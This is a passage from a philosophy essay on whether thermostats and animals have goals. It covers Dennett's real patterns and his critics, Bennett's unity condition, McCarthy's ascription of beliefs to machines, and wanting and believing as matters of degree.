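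If Fodor is right, Ella's beliefs are sentences written in her brain, and those sentences could settle the disagreement about her. On his view, the orderly pattern exists in pure form inside the head, and slips and accidents partly hide it from observers. Dennett noted that he made his six frames this way, using a program that printed perfect bars and then spoiled them with noise.

But a process with no perfect bars in it can produce similar frames. Dennett scattered black dots so that they clustered around five evenly spaced columns and thinned out between them. Then the program repeatedly chose three neighbouring dots, one above another, and gave all three the colour most of them already had. This gradually produced fairly sharp edges. Dennett and Churchland thought that language does something similar to our beliefs. Brain activity is complicated and continuous, but people have to report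 it in separate words, which make it look more definite than it is.

Dennett still had to explain why our behaviour is so orderly if there are no inner sentences behind it. He suggested that evolution and learning tend to preserve good design. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, although the bird has no record of them, and a person might reason well in a similar way. He also argued that beliefs still have effects on this account. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and we can predict this better from what passers-by will take the sign to mean than from its colour or lettering.

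Fodor could still be right about brains. Dennett admitted that you can tell his two kinds of frame apart by looking closely, since the second process often puts edges a dot or so out of place. Neuroscience could therefore help determine whether anything deeper could settle the question about Ella. Even if Fodor is wrong, Dennett claimed only that such a stand-off between interpretations is possible, and he gave no example of one.

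The philosopher Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. On Dennett's reading, Rorty could say that ascribing beliefs seems to work only because the people who do it encourage each other. Dennett answered that you will navigate the coast of Maine better with an up-to-date chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart represents the coast accurately. Nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them to others. We can check the success of the intentional stance in the same way.

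Dennett agreed with Churchland that neuroscience could predict more than folk psychology does, but he thought a description of every neuron might be hardly shorter than the bit map and nearly useless in practice.

Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks this misses Churchland's point. Churchland wants an explanation without gaps, however long, so he has no reason to care that a noisy description is convenient. But Champagne eventually sides with Dennett, because every science compresses. Astronomers use Newton's laws, which leave out most of the detail, rather than just recording where each planet has been. This is a good defence of compression in general, but it doesn't show that beliefs and desires are the best way to compress what people do.

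### Too many patterns

Any set of data is the sum of any pattern you choose and a remainder. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues from this that if any pattern is real, they all are. Scientists often find several patterns in the same data. For example, the sea surface is about 20 kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. Uneven gravity makes it about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, relative to a reference surface. It is about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, because of things like tides, currents and winds. Oceanographers studying one of these patterns treat the others as noise.

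McAllister argues that compression can't separate real patterns from bogus ones. Suppose some cause produces a pattern P, which gives the shortest description of the data. If we keep that cause but change everything else that affects the data, we can hide P in noise and make a bogus pattern Q give the shortest description instead, even though the cause of P is still at work.

McAllister thinks successful prediction doesn't help pick out the real patterns either. If pattern Q fits new data badly, we can say that Q is still there with more noise, and he thinks any limit on how much noise to allow would be arbitrary.

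Dennett's criterion is stronger than this suggests, because it requires only that a pattern give a description shorter than the bit map, not the shortest one possible. P and Q can therefore both pass. The limit isn't arbitrary, since a description as long as the bit map saves nothing. It also excludes nearly all of McAllister's combinations of pattern and remainder, because those take at least as many bits as the original data.

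If P really does disappear into the noise, the case is like Dennett's frame F. Dennett refused to say that F contains bar code merely because a bar-printing program produced it, since he thought an indiscernible pattern was close to a contradiction. He was looking for order in the data rather than their cause, which is what McAllister wants to know. Dennett never answered him. According to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Dennett had planned a short response to each chapter of the book that includes McAllister's, but died before the book came out.

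The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to exclude patterns that add nothing by proposing that we accept only the patterns we need for a complete description of the data. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, showed that this definition still admits such patterns. Suppose that some data consist of a 600 MB random string written twice. Noticing that the first 200 MB of the string occurs twice tells you something about the data. If you add 200 MB of unrelated digits to that piece, the result tells you nothing more, but it still meets Ladyman and Ross's definition.

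Suñé and Martínez would discard a pattern if a simpler one provides all its information about the data. This would remove the padded string but wouldn't force us to choose between Brown and Jones, because each of their interpretations gives information about Ella that the other doesn't. They also admit that we can make any string a real pattern by writing it out twice and calling the result data. They reply that the data have to come from actual research, but leave open what should count.

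Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks critics who invent perverse patterns expect too much from a definition, because it isn't meant to decide by itself which patterns matter. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, gives more weight to usefulness and says a pattern is real to the extent that theories that include it explain and predict well. For example, a small box of water may contain around 10²⁴ molecules, and physicists would need six numbers to give the position and velocity of each one. They can instead describe how the water's density, pressure and temperature vary across the box.

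Physicists can derive much of the behaviour of fluids from that of molecules, but nobody has derived beliefs from neurons in this way. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, complained that Dennett avoided saying exactly how the intentional level is related to physical ones, and thought his notion of a pattern was too weak and indeterminate to explain the relation.

### How much interpretation a pattern needs

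Millhouse raised a more basic objection in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022). Dennett assumed that a simple high-level model is a compressed version of a system's fine-grained behaviour, and Millhouse argued that the practice of data scientists undermines this assumption. Someone who wanted to predict the moves of the chess player made of cells, for example, would record positions and moves, then fit a model to that record. The model might compress the record very well, but it wouldn't compress the cells' behaviour, because the analyst ignored nearly all of the cells when deciding what to record.

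The record may also not show how the machine chooses its moves. Two programs can use different methods and always make the same moves, so we can't tell from the moves alone which program is running. The analyst might be able to distinguish them by also recording how long each move took. Dennett didn't say how detailed the data must be before we can infer what a thing believes or wants.

Millhouse proposed looking at the interpretation we need to find a pattern in a system, as well as at the model. The more complicated the interpretation, the less real the pattern is. According to the Santa Fe Institute, one of his examples is a well-known experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that seemed to correspond to thinking about other people's points of view. The researchers wanted to show how easily people can read something into brain data that isn't there.

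Millhouse measures the complexity of an interpretation by the length of the program needed to compute it. Geometry Matters quotes his explanation that an interpretation will be simpler if the physical states that stand for the same thing resemble one another and differ from those that stand for something else. If the chess player always uses the same stream of gliders for the same move, a short key matching gliders to moves is enough for the whole game. Reading a chess game into television static would require a new entry for every move, so the key itself would have to contain the whole game.

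This is an improvement, but a short key isn't enough to show that something has goals. The lectern's key is very short, because the lectern has one position and one supposed desire. We still have to compare that desire with the rival description to rule it out, and the comparison is harder to settle for the thermostat.

John Haugeland raised a different problem in his 1993 essay *Pattern and Being*. He pointed out that Dennett used two ideas of a pattern, an orderly arrangement of elements and something that an observer can recognise. We can identify the dots in the frames before we look for order in them, but we can't identify a rook or a threat in chess without already understanding the game. Ella is more like chess, because in Dennett's picture of her each dot stands for a belief or something similar, not for a movement of her body. So Brown and Jones have no neutral bit map of Ella's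 mind that they could both use to measure how much they had saved.

Dennett could answer that they have a neutral record of what she does and can bet on that. This is a good answer for prediction, but we then have to compare the interpretations by how well their bets do, and can no longer just count bits as we did with the frames.

### Patterns in what the senses receive

Gładziejewski connects Dennett's criterion with the theory that brains constantly predict what their senses will receive and learn from their mistakes. Because no brain could calculate the shortest possible description of anything, he uses a simpler measure: the length of a model, L(M), plus the number of bits needed to correct its errors, L(D|M). The preferred model is the one with the lowest total.

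He illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110, ignoring the bits needed to say "repeat" and counting one bit for each wrong digit. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits for the model and 10 for errors, or 12 bits. Repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 + 2 = 10 bits, and writing out the whole string takes 16. The second model is the best of these three, but repeating 01101110 twice would be better, since it has no errors and takes only 8 bits. The method can pick the best model only from those that someone, or some brain, has thought of.

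The same calculation has a well-known interpretation in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a model given the data is proportional to P(M) × P(D|M), the model's initial probability times the probability of the data if the model is true. If we give shorter models a higher initial probability and use fewer bits for data that a model makes more likely, the model with the lowest total is also the most probable. Gładziejewski suggests that people come to see a world of ordinary objects in this way, by finding patterns in what their senses receive. He concludes that our everyday picture of the world captures the structure of its causes, and could do so even if we were wrong about what the causes are made of.

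This may help explain why people take the intentional stance so readily. A brain that has to predict other people would benefit from learning a short model of them, and beliefs and desires may provide one. But Gładziejewski sets aside the question of which patterns are best, and he agrees with Dennett that the answer depends partly on the goals and limits of whoever uses them. Brown and Jones could each have learned a short model of Ella by watching her and still disagree about what she will do.

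## An animal with only one way to catch flies: Bennett's stricter test

A thermostat keeps a room near one temperature, and that regularity is as real as the bars in Dennett's frames. Whether it gives the thermostat a goal depends on which other description we compare the goal description with. Dennett never specified which to use, but Jonathan Bennett did. Bennett considered himself Dennett's ally, but in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* he argued that a proper test would have saved Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are".

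In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett agreed that we can learn something from thermostats. A thermostat at least fits the usual pattern of doing what it "thinks" will bring about what it "wants". Vending machines, which philosophers had also used as examples, don't fit. Ned Block described a drinks machine with a state that he compared to wanting a nickel, but the machine never does anything to get a nickel, because it only operates when a customer puts one in.

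### Why bring in goals at all?

Chemistry applies to far more things than beliefs and desires do, and it can be more precise. If chemistry can explain every movement an animal makes, we need a reason to explain any of them by what the animal wants.

One reason to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires is Descartes's view that some of what people do has no physical explanation, but Bennett said that nobody believes this today. A more modest reason is that we often don't know the chemical explanation, but then we ought to stop using beliefs and desires as we learn more. Some of Dennett's remarks suggest that we don't need a reason because we are free to take whatever stance we like, and Bennett blamed this attitude for the ascription of beliefs and goals to thermostats. He thought a better reason was that a goal can group together pieces of behaviour that have nothing else in common, which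 Dennett had explained very well but never made a requirement.

Bennett's *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) describes an animal threatened by a predator. Someone who knows what the animal wants may be able to predict only that it will do something to improve its chances, such as climbing, swimming or lying still. A physiologist with superhuman knowledge of its brain could predict every limb movement. But a slightly less perfect physiologist could predict only that it will go towards a tree and make roughly the movements of climbing. It might not hold on tightly enough, so this physiologist can't tell whether it will do anything likely to save it. The less perfect physiologist and the person who knows what the animal wants can therefore each predict something the other can't. Nozick's Martians avoid this problem only because their predictions are exact.

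### The unity condition

Bennett called his requirement the *unity condition*. It says that a system really has a goal G only if some set of its inputs and outputs meets both of these requirements:

1. A single account in terms of beliefs and desires covers the whole set. On each occasion, the system did what it did because it thought this was the way to get G.
2. No single mechanical generalisation covers the whole set.

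The second requirement would be useless without a limit on what counts as a single generalisation, because we can turn any list of rules into one long rule by joining them with "or". Bennett therefore required the inputs to be all of one *sensory* kind and the outputs all of one *motor* kind. He contrasted these with *evidential* and *instrumental* kinds, which we can't define without mentioning what the animal might achieve.

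| | Defined by its own features | Defined by its connection with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Sensory kind, such as a particular smell | Evidential kind, such as any sign that the animal can get food |
| Output | Motor kind, such as a particular movement of the tongue | Instrumental kind, such as any movement likely to get food |

Bennett preferred a rule linking a sensory kind to a motor kind over one linking an evidential kind to an instrumental kind, provided the first rule covers the behaviour. We may use the second sort of rule with full confidence only when no simpler rule unifies the behaviour.

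Whether inputs belong to one sensory kind depends on the animal's senses, not ours. Suppose an animal reacts whenever another animal nearby is frightened. To us, these occasions may seem to have nothing in common except various signs of fear, but if frightened animals all give off the same smell and this animal detects it, its inputs belong to one sensory kind. Inputs that differ only in a few adjustable quantities, such as direction and distance, also count as one kind.

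Bennett defines the rival description more precisely than Dennett did. The Martians' physics doesn't count as a rival, because a complete account of the particles in a stockbroker doesn't link one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement. The Martians therefore couldn't use Bennett's test to show that stockbrokers want nothing.

### The thermostat's goal and its switching rule

We can describe Bennett's thermostat as doing what it can to keep the room close to 68°F (20°C). We can also say that its switch closes whenever the thermostat's own temperature falls to 66°F and opens whenever it rises to 70°F. Both descriptions cover exactly the same behaviour, but the second mentions no goal, and we can explain why it holds by describing only how the thermostat works.

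The switching rule handles the child's candle slightly better, because it predicts that the switch will open without ascribing a false belief to the thermostat. Turning the dial doesn't give us a reason to ascribe a goal either. If you set the thermostat four degrees higher, both switching temperatures go up by four degrees, so we still have one rule with one adjustable number.

Bennett concluded that the goal account is "false and should be rejected", however useful it may be for philosophers. In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett (1983) preferred the mechanical account in such cases because its concepts apply more widely, and he thought it should perhaps be preferred even if it needed two or three rules.

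The comparison shows only that we don't need the goal to explain the behaviour, since two descriptions of the same behaviour can both be true. To call the goal account false, Bennett also needs his view that nothing has beliefs or desires unless they help to explain what it does. McCarthy wouldn't accept this, because he thought an ascription could be legitimate without being very useful. But anyone who thinks, as Dennett does, that we ascribe beliefs and desires in order to explain behaviour has some reason to agree with Bennett.

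### A tongue, some tentacles and a rabbit

When a chameleon flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, we can plausibly say that it wants to eat the fly and thinks this is the way to do it. Suppose we then discover that one fairly simple mechanism controls all of this behaviour. A nearby fly triggers the tongue, and the fly's position sets the direction. Bennett expected thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" He took this response as evidence that we already accept something like the unity condition.

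He also imagined a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. This usually gets it food, but we can describe the movement and predict when it will happen without mentioning food. So we have no more reason to say that this animal wants food than to say that the chameleon does.

An animal that hunts rabbits may smell one, hear another and see a third. It runs, dodges, climbs, digs, swims, leaps and bites, and sometimes it keeps still and quiet. These activities use different muscles, or the same muscles in different ways. The only simple description that fits every hunt is that the animal had evidence that it could get food by doing something, and did it. This animal passes Bennett's test, and we can predict that it will go after the next rabbit even if we can't say how.

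Such an animal needs a great many mechanisms. Descartes thought that no machine could have enough of them to act sensibly in every situation, as people do. Bennett replied that two mechanisms can share most of their material, and that Descartes had no idea how small the working parts of a brain are.

The hunter will also make mistakes, so we can't require that food be available every time. Bennett required only that each situation be similar, as far as the animal can tell, to ones where it could really get food and its movement would probably have worked. So an animal that digs up an empty burrow can still be looking for rabbits.

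### Could finding a mechanism take away a mind?

Donald Davidson objected that, on Bennett's view, a creature could lose its beliefs and desires because scientists had discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that Davidson had misunderstood him, since his test depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not whether anyone knows about it. If the chameleon has only one, it never wanted flies, and the discovery corrects our mistake. This is a good reply, and it implies that if an engineer and a child disagree about whether a thermostat has a goal, only one of them can be right.

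Christopher Peacocke objected by asking whether we must say that a creature with only one way of catching flies doesn't want to catch them.

Bennett thought this description could fit two different creatures. One always makes the same movement in response to the same kind of stimulus. He saw no strong reason to say that it wants flies, and said he would think worse of his theory if the theory implied that it does. The other also has only one movement, but makes it in response to many different signs that a fly is near. This creature seems to pursue a goal, and it passes the test because the signs do not all belong to one sensory kind.

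Peacocke's criticism had led Bennett to modify his earlier position slightly and accept that varied inputs are enough even if the output is always the same. His example was an animal that always gives the same warning call but recognises predators from many different clues. The reverse case, which Bennett called magic, can't occur. If exactly the same smell sometimes made an animal run, sometimes climb and sometimes dig, and it usually chose the right one, nothing could explain how it knew which to do.

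In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett considers an animal that catches flies but sometimes takes in a bit of bark that the wind blows past. We might say that it mistook the bark for a fly, or that it only ever wanted something small and dark. If it also catches flies in other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark, we have evidence that it wants flies and made a mistake. If it has only one movement for catching flies, triggered by one stimulus, and does nothing else involving flies or bark, perhaps we shouldn't explain this behaviour by beliefs and desires at all. But Bennett allows that we may reasonably do so if the rest of its behaviour is complex enough, even if we can't decide exactly what it wants.

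This concession gives Peacocke part of what he asked for. If an animal's other behaviour justifies ascribing beliefs and desires to it, the animal might want flies despite having only one way to catch them. The concession doesn't extend to the thermostat, which has no other behaviour.

### How could anyone know?

Bennett thought we can easily rule out a single mechanism, even though we know little about what happens in detail inside most animals' nervous systems. When an animal uses many senses and many sets of muscles to get food, it is reasonable to believe that no one mechanism produces all of that behavior.

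Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, described how the evidence might build up. An animal makes a certain noise whenever it sees a clear sky with a black patch near the middle. The noise could be a simple reflex or a warning to its group about a predator. We then find other kinds of stimulus that also set it off, eventually dozens. These stimuli may have nothing in common. We may find that a faint smell or high-pitched sound was present every time, so that a single reflex explains the noise. Or the occasions may share only the fact that each gave the animal evidence of a predator, which would support the view that it believed one was near.

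An experimenter can help decide between these possibilities. If an animal always makes the same movement when it smells a leopard, Bennett would give it other signs of leopards and put it in situations where that movement wouldn't help it escape. If it still avoids leopards, perhaps after some chance to learn, a rule linking that smell to that movement is not enough to explain its behavior.

Real cases can be hard to judge. Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, discussed work on cockerels by Peter Marler's group at Rockefeller University. A cockerel that sees an apparent predator is most likely to give an alarm call if a female of its species is in the next cage. It is less likely to call if its neighbour is male, and it hardly ever calls if the cage is empty or holds another species. The cockerel seems to intend to warn its neighbour, but the call might instead be a fixed response to seeing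 the predator and the neighbour at once, since Marler told Bennett that the cockerel could see into the next cage. Bennett wanted to know what a cockerel would do if it had only indirect evidence of its neighbour, and he guessed that the wiring would turn out to be only slightly complicated.

### Why the mechanisms belong together

A sceptic could still say that "it seeks food" is just shorthand for a long list of reflexes. Bennett saw a related gap in his own account and explained it with the example of a man called Joe. Of the cities Joe knows, he hates all and only those whose governments have a ward system. He hates each of these cities, about forty in all, for a different reason. The link with ward systems is therefore a coincidence, and it gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next city he visits that has one.

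An animal could likewise have many food-getting mechanisms by luck. If so, seeing it follow a smell to a rabbit would give us no reason to expect it to follow a sound. Bennett held that we must have been able to predict behaviour from whatever explains it, so he also required that the mechanisms not have come together by coincidence. Natural selection can meet this requirement. If an animal has certain mechanisms because they got its ancestors food, it probably has others for the same reason. Learning can meet it too, since an animal that wants food and learns from experience has probably picked up methods we haven't seen. So can a designer who gave the animal all the mechanisms to make it pursue food.

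In an earlier book, Bennett had imagined a lake whose behaviour tended to preserve the local wildlife. He had said that the only reason it lacked the goal of preserving wildlife was that a simple mechanical rule covered what it did. Readers objected that this couldn't be the only reason, and he came to agree, which is partly why he adopted this view.

This extra requirement answers the sceptic, because attributing a goal to an animal gives us reason to expect reflexes that we couldn't predict from a list of the ones we already know.

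### Many thermostats with one goal

McCarthy's best argument for ascribing beliefs to thermostats was that the beliefs stay the same across thermostats with very different mechanisms. But those thermostats also share a switching rule, so this only resembles the unity Bennett was looking for. The goal covers more than any single switching rule only when we consider a wider range of devices, including coolers and window-openers.

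This still doesn't give any one of them a goal. Suppose the furnace breaks down on a cold, sunny day. What we know about coolers and window-openers gives us no reason to expect the thermostat to find another way to warm the room, such as raising a blind. It will close its switch at 66°F and do nothing more. But if we have seen the hunter chase rabbits in several ways, we have some reason to expect it to dig for one.

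The shared goal does help us predict what people will make. If we know that people like their rooms at about 68°F, we can expect a manufacturer in a hot country to sell devices that cool rooms to that temperature. Mousetraps are similar. Some use a spring, some use glue and some drop the mouse into a bucket, and perhaps all they have in common is that they catch mice. They have that in common because people, not the traps, want to catch mice.

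Unity across devices therefore can't substitute for unity across one device's behaviour, but it gives an observer who deals with many devices a reason to describe them in the same terms. McCarthy wanted programs that could get information from other machines without knowing how each machine stored it, and ascribing knowledge to all of them is a sensible way to do that. But this is a reason for choosing a vocabulary, and it would apply even if each machine followed one simple rule. We would have more reason to ascribe a goal to a single controller that ran the furnace, the cooler and the windows, and relied on many different signs to choose between them, than to any number of separate thermostats.

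## A thermostat made richer step by step: wanting as a matter of degree

Bennett's test excludes the simple thermostat, but it might admit a single controller that kept a house warm in many different ways. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagined turning a thermostat into something like this by adding parts one at a time. He argued that there is no particular point at which it would start to have real beliefs about the room.

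### "The A is too F"

Dennett first granted the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. It could believe that the room was too cold or too hot, that the boiler was on or off, and that it should turn on the boiler if it wanted the room warmer. In McCarthy's earlier account, the thermostat had no belief about whether the heat was on.

Dennett then decided that even this was too much, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or boilers. He replaced the words with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K.

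We can't fill in the letters by looking at the thermostat, because the same device could do other jobs. It could regulate the amount of water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a pump, or the speed of a train if it were connected to a speedometer and a throttle. Its inner workings would be the same in all three cases. We can say it has a belief about *this* boiler only because someone has connected it to this boiler, and rewiring it would change what the belief was about.

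### Adding senses and skills

Dennett first gives the thermostat more ways to learn the temperature. It gets an eye of sorts that can pick out huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is. It also gets some facts about geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. Dennett then has it choose its boiler fuel, buy the fuel from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and check the weather stripping.

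Each addition leaves fewer things that the device's states could be about, roughly as follows:

| Addition | What the device could still be regulating |
|---|---|
| None | Anything that someone can connect to a sensor and a switch, such as temperature, water level or speed |
| An eye for shivering people | Something with a second, visible sign that goes with the first reading |
| An ear | Something that people nearby also notice and talk about |
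| Facts about geography | Something that varies with place and season as temperature does |
| Buying fuel and checking for draughts | Something that also depends on fuel and draughts, which leaves little except the warmth of a building |

A single addition may not rule out much. An eye that detects only shivering is just one more wire, which someone could connect to a gauge on the water tank. A patient engineer could also find a use for the check on the weather stripping, since tanks leak just as houses let in draughts. But she would also have to find something about tanks that corresponds to Winnipeg in December, and all her substitutes would have to fit together. Dennett therefore wanted the eye to be general-purpose, which would make the device vastly more complicated inside.

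The new parts also connect the device's beliefs with one another. It can use its location and the month to infer that the room is cold, then use that conclusion to decide whether to buy fuel. Anyone who reinterprets one belief must also reinterpret the others that depend on it.

If you moved a simple thermostat from a room to a tank, it would work as before, but an enriched one would detect the change in its surroundings and update its beliefs. If we keep enriching the device, Dennett says, we eventually can't imagine any other setting in which it would work. At that point we say it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

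Other interpretations are still possible in principle, even for people. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that what its inhabitants call water has a different chemical composition. If someone instantly swapped you with your double there, you would never notice. Dennett compares you to the thermostat, which works the same way whether it is regulating temperature or speed. But your Twin Earth has to be an almost perfect copy of Earth, whereas the thermostat would work the same way even if it were attached to a water tank.

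McCarthy enriched the thermostat for a different reason. In *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), he planned to elaborate it until it was hard to say what we know about it without using mental terms. His draft of the article describes a home climate controller that knows what temperature and humidity each family member likes and can detect who is in the room. When several people are there, it finds a compromise that takes into account who most recently had to put up with a climate they disliked. The manufacturer's psychologists have also given it a formula for working out social rank from how loudly people speak.

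Someone in an uncomfortable room might think that the controller is trying to do the right thing but has a stuck valve, that it has confused them with Grandpa, or that it considers Grandpa more important and is keeping the room hot in case he comes in. The full explanation is in a technical appendix in small print, but a child who can't read it can still say, "Tell it Grandpa's not here now."

McCarthy's controller shows when mental terms help an observer, while Dennett's shows how a device's own connections limit what its states can be about. A device could improve in one of these ways and not the other. For example, a tangled program attached to a single sensor might be very hard to describe, though nothing about it would tie its states to temperature.

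### "No magic moment"

Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it. A simple thermostat's representation fits almost anything. Fancier thermostats have more demanding representations, household robots would have still more demanding ones, and the series eventually reaches people.

Dennett also warned that the difference in degree is very great. If you understand how a simple thermostat works inside, you have learned hardly anything about how a person does. You couldn't build a person by adding more and more parts to a thermostat, because complexity grows too fast. He estimated that adding ten per cent more inputs, or words to recognise, tends to make a system orders of magnitude more complex. The brain must have some way round this problem, and he thought a language-like system of representation was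 the best guess anyone had.

But his construction is mostly about belief. Each step makes it clearer what the device's states are about, while its main goal stays the same. Buying fuel gives it some lesser goals, such as finding a cheap dealer. To say that *wanting* comes in degrees, we need to know what there is more or less of.

### Five things that come in degrees

At least five things vary between a thermostat and a person. Two of them are how reliably the intentional stance predicts a thing and how many beliefs and desires it ascribes. Another is how specific their content is. We can also ask how much varied behaviour only a goal unites, and how large the predictive gain is over the best description that people could use instead. Here are rough scores for a thermostat, Dennett's clam and a person:

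| | Simple thermostat | Clam | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of prediction | Very high, until a part breaks | Probably high | High for broad predictions, low for exact ones |
| Number of attitudes | Three beliefs and one goal | A few | Too many to count |
| Specificity of content | Very low | Low | Very high |
| Unity of behaviour | None | Little or none | Very high |
| Predictive gain | None over its switching rule | Small or none | Very large |

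The clam's scores are guesses, since they depend on how many different signs of danger make it shut. It scores slightly higher than the thermostat for content because nobody can detach its senses and muscles and connect them to a train. The person's number of attitudes is also hard to determine, and Dennett doubted that anyone could devise an agreed way to count beliefs.

Ascribing beliefs and goals predicts a thermostat's behavior more reliably than a person's, but the thermostat falls short of the person in every other respect. This is why Dennett's definition of a believer needs the word "voluminously" as well as "reliably". The lectern's behavior is even more reliably predictable than the thermostat's, since it always does what something that wanted to stay put would do.

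The scales can also rank more interesting systems differently. Treating a chess computer as wanting to win gives us a large predictive gain, but the content of its beliefs isn't very specific, since it would make the same moves if its pieces stood for armies or companies under the same rules. The clam probably ranks higher on content and lower on predictive gain. We can't say which has wants to a greater degree until someone decides how much each scale matters, and Dennett's construction provides no way to decide that.

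Ascribing wants can improve our predictions more for one version of a machine than for another. In his notes, McCarthy discusses a computer that beeps when it "wants more paper in the printer". If it beeps only when the printer is empty, the mention of wanting adds nothing. But McCarthy noted that a computer might ask for paper early because it expects a long print job, or because the competent operator is about to go off duty. It might also beep because it wrongly believes that the paper is running out. In all these cases, "it wants more paper" would still explain the beep even though the printer isn't out of paper.

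### Weak wants and borderline wanters

A person who would quite like a cup of tea wants it only weakly, but is clearly capable of wanting things. So the strength of a want is different from the degree to which something counts as having wants at all.

We usually judge the strength of a want by what someone would give up to satisfy it. The simple thermostat has only one goal, so it has nothing to give up. Connecting it to a bigger furnace would warm the room faster, but that is no reason to say the thermostat wants warmth more. McCarthy's climate controller has conflicting goals, because it has to balance Grandpa's comfort against everyone else's. We could compare the strength of these goals while still doubting whether the controller really wants anything.

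Vagueness is also easy to confuse with convenience. The word "tall" is vague, and a man who is five foot eleven is a borderline case however much we know about his height. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is convenient for a child but not for an engineer because of what each of them knows. If "wants" is vague in the way "tall" is, some things will be borderline cases of wanting even for an observer who knows all the facts.

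*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, gives an example in which both vagueness and convenience matter. His computer is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. If his son wants to play games on a plane, he can call it stable. If a friend wants to print her dissertation, he should say it isn't. The short answer depends on who is asking, but the full answer, which gives the conditions under which the computer crashes, is the same for everyone.

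Dennett accepted something similar about people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. He compared asking exactly what such a person believes to asking for the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. There may be no right answer, but he held that when there is none, that is an objective fact, and so is the reason for it. So wanting can come in degrees without depending on the observer.

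### Off the bottom of the scale

Even if no single step between a thermostat and a person is the one where wanting begins, it doesn't follow that the thermostat wants things a little. If you take away a rich man's money one coin at a time, no single coin makes him stop being rich, but he still ends up with nothing.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett agreed that the justification for ascribing beliefs and desires comes in degrees, but said that things can "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". He thought thermostats do, because a single mechanical rule covers everything they do. Dennett had written that nothing could be an intentional system "of any interest" without a great deal of complexity. Bennett wanted to replace this with the claim that nothing simpler could *genuinely* be one.

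Dennett's thermostat clearly fails Bennett's condition when it has only one sensor and one switch. Once it can also detect shivering people by sight, we need two mechanical rules to explain its behavior, and it is debatable whether that is enough to make a goal worth mentioning. By the time it uses dozens of signs and has many ways to warm a house, it clearly passes. No particular part makes the difference, so Dennett is right that there is no magic moment, but the original device may still want nothing at all.

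The thermostat's scores on the other scales don't show that it has beliefs. Counting three beliefs already assumes that it has some, so the count can't be evidence that it does. Its high reliability isn't evidence either, since the lectern's is higher.

### Starting the numbers at two

In his reply to Searle, McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1 to argue for including the simplest cases. In *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), he compared leaving them out to starting the number system at two. In another draft, he noted that most languages treat one differently from larger numbers, and that people began to consider zero a number only in the eighteenth century. There he compared the thermostat to one and a stone to zero.

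Without zero, we could subtract three from five but not five from five, and our rules of arithmetic would need exceptions. A theory of belief might likewise be simpler if it covered thermostats than if it made an exception for them. This is a good reply to anyone who would exclude them just because the idea of a thermostat with beliefs sounds silly.

The argument is less effective against Bennett, who has no special clause for thermostats. His condition excludes them for the same reason it would exclude a chameleon with only one fly-catching mechanism. He could even accept the comparison with numbers. McCarthy's theory covers stones by ascribing no beliefs to them, which corresponds to zero, and Bennett can cover thermostats in the same way. The comparison doesn't show whether a thermostat is more like zero or one.

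McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, rather than using a yes-or-no test for minds, partly for a practical reason. If we defined a mind by most of the qualities that people have, the machines of 1983 would all fail, and we would lose the help that everyday psychology gives us in understanding them.

### "Sorta" believing

In later work, Dennett used the word "sorta" for the cases in between. Big Think quotes him as saying there is "no principled line above which true comprehension is to be found", even among people. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" sorta understands her own sentence. She may know that her father goes to a hospital every day, but not what he does there.

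Dennett took the same view of goals in an article with the biologist Michael Levin, which Mind Matters (2020) quotes. They rejected the idea that humans have real goals while everything else has only metaphorical ones, and wanted to replace this distinction with "a continuum of how much agency any system has". Bennett's objection could still apply, because a system's place on the continuum might be zero.

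The blog post *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2013) complains that "sorta" changes its meaning from case to case. Dennett applies it to evolution, electronic circuits and human understanding, and the post suggests that he relies on readers not noticing the difference. The criticism is fair if "sorta" is supposed to name a single quantity. The child sorta understands her sentence because she knows some of what follows from it but not the rest. A thermostat sorta believes that the room is too cold because its state varies with the temperature and controls the heating, though that state could equally well be about a water tank. The word is harmless as long as we can say what is present and what is missing, as we can in these two cases.

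### In-between believing

Schwitzgebel (2001) gives a more careful account of partial belief in *In Between*. He defines an in-between state as one in which it isn't quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they don't.

In one of his examples, Ben reads an email saying the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He understands at once that he must take another route. But the next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual until he sees it and remembers the email, and he does the same the day after. He also forgets to allow extra time, and asks his wife to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes past the shop.

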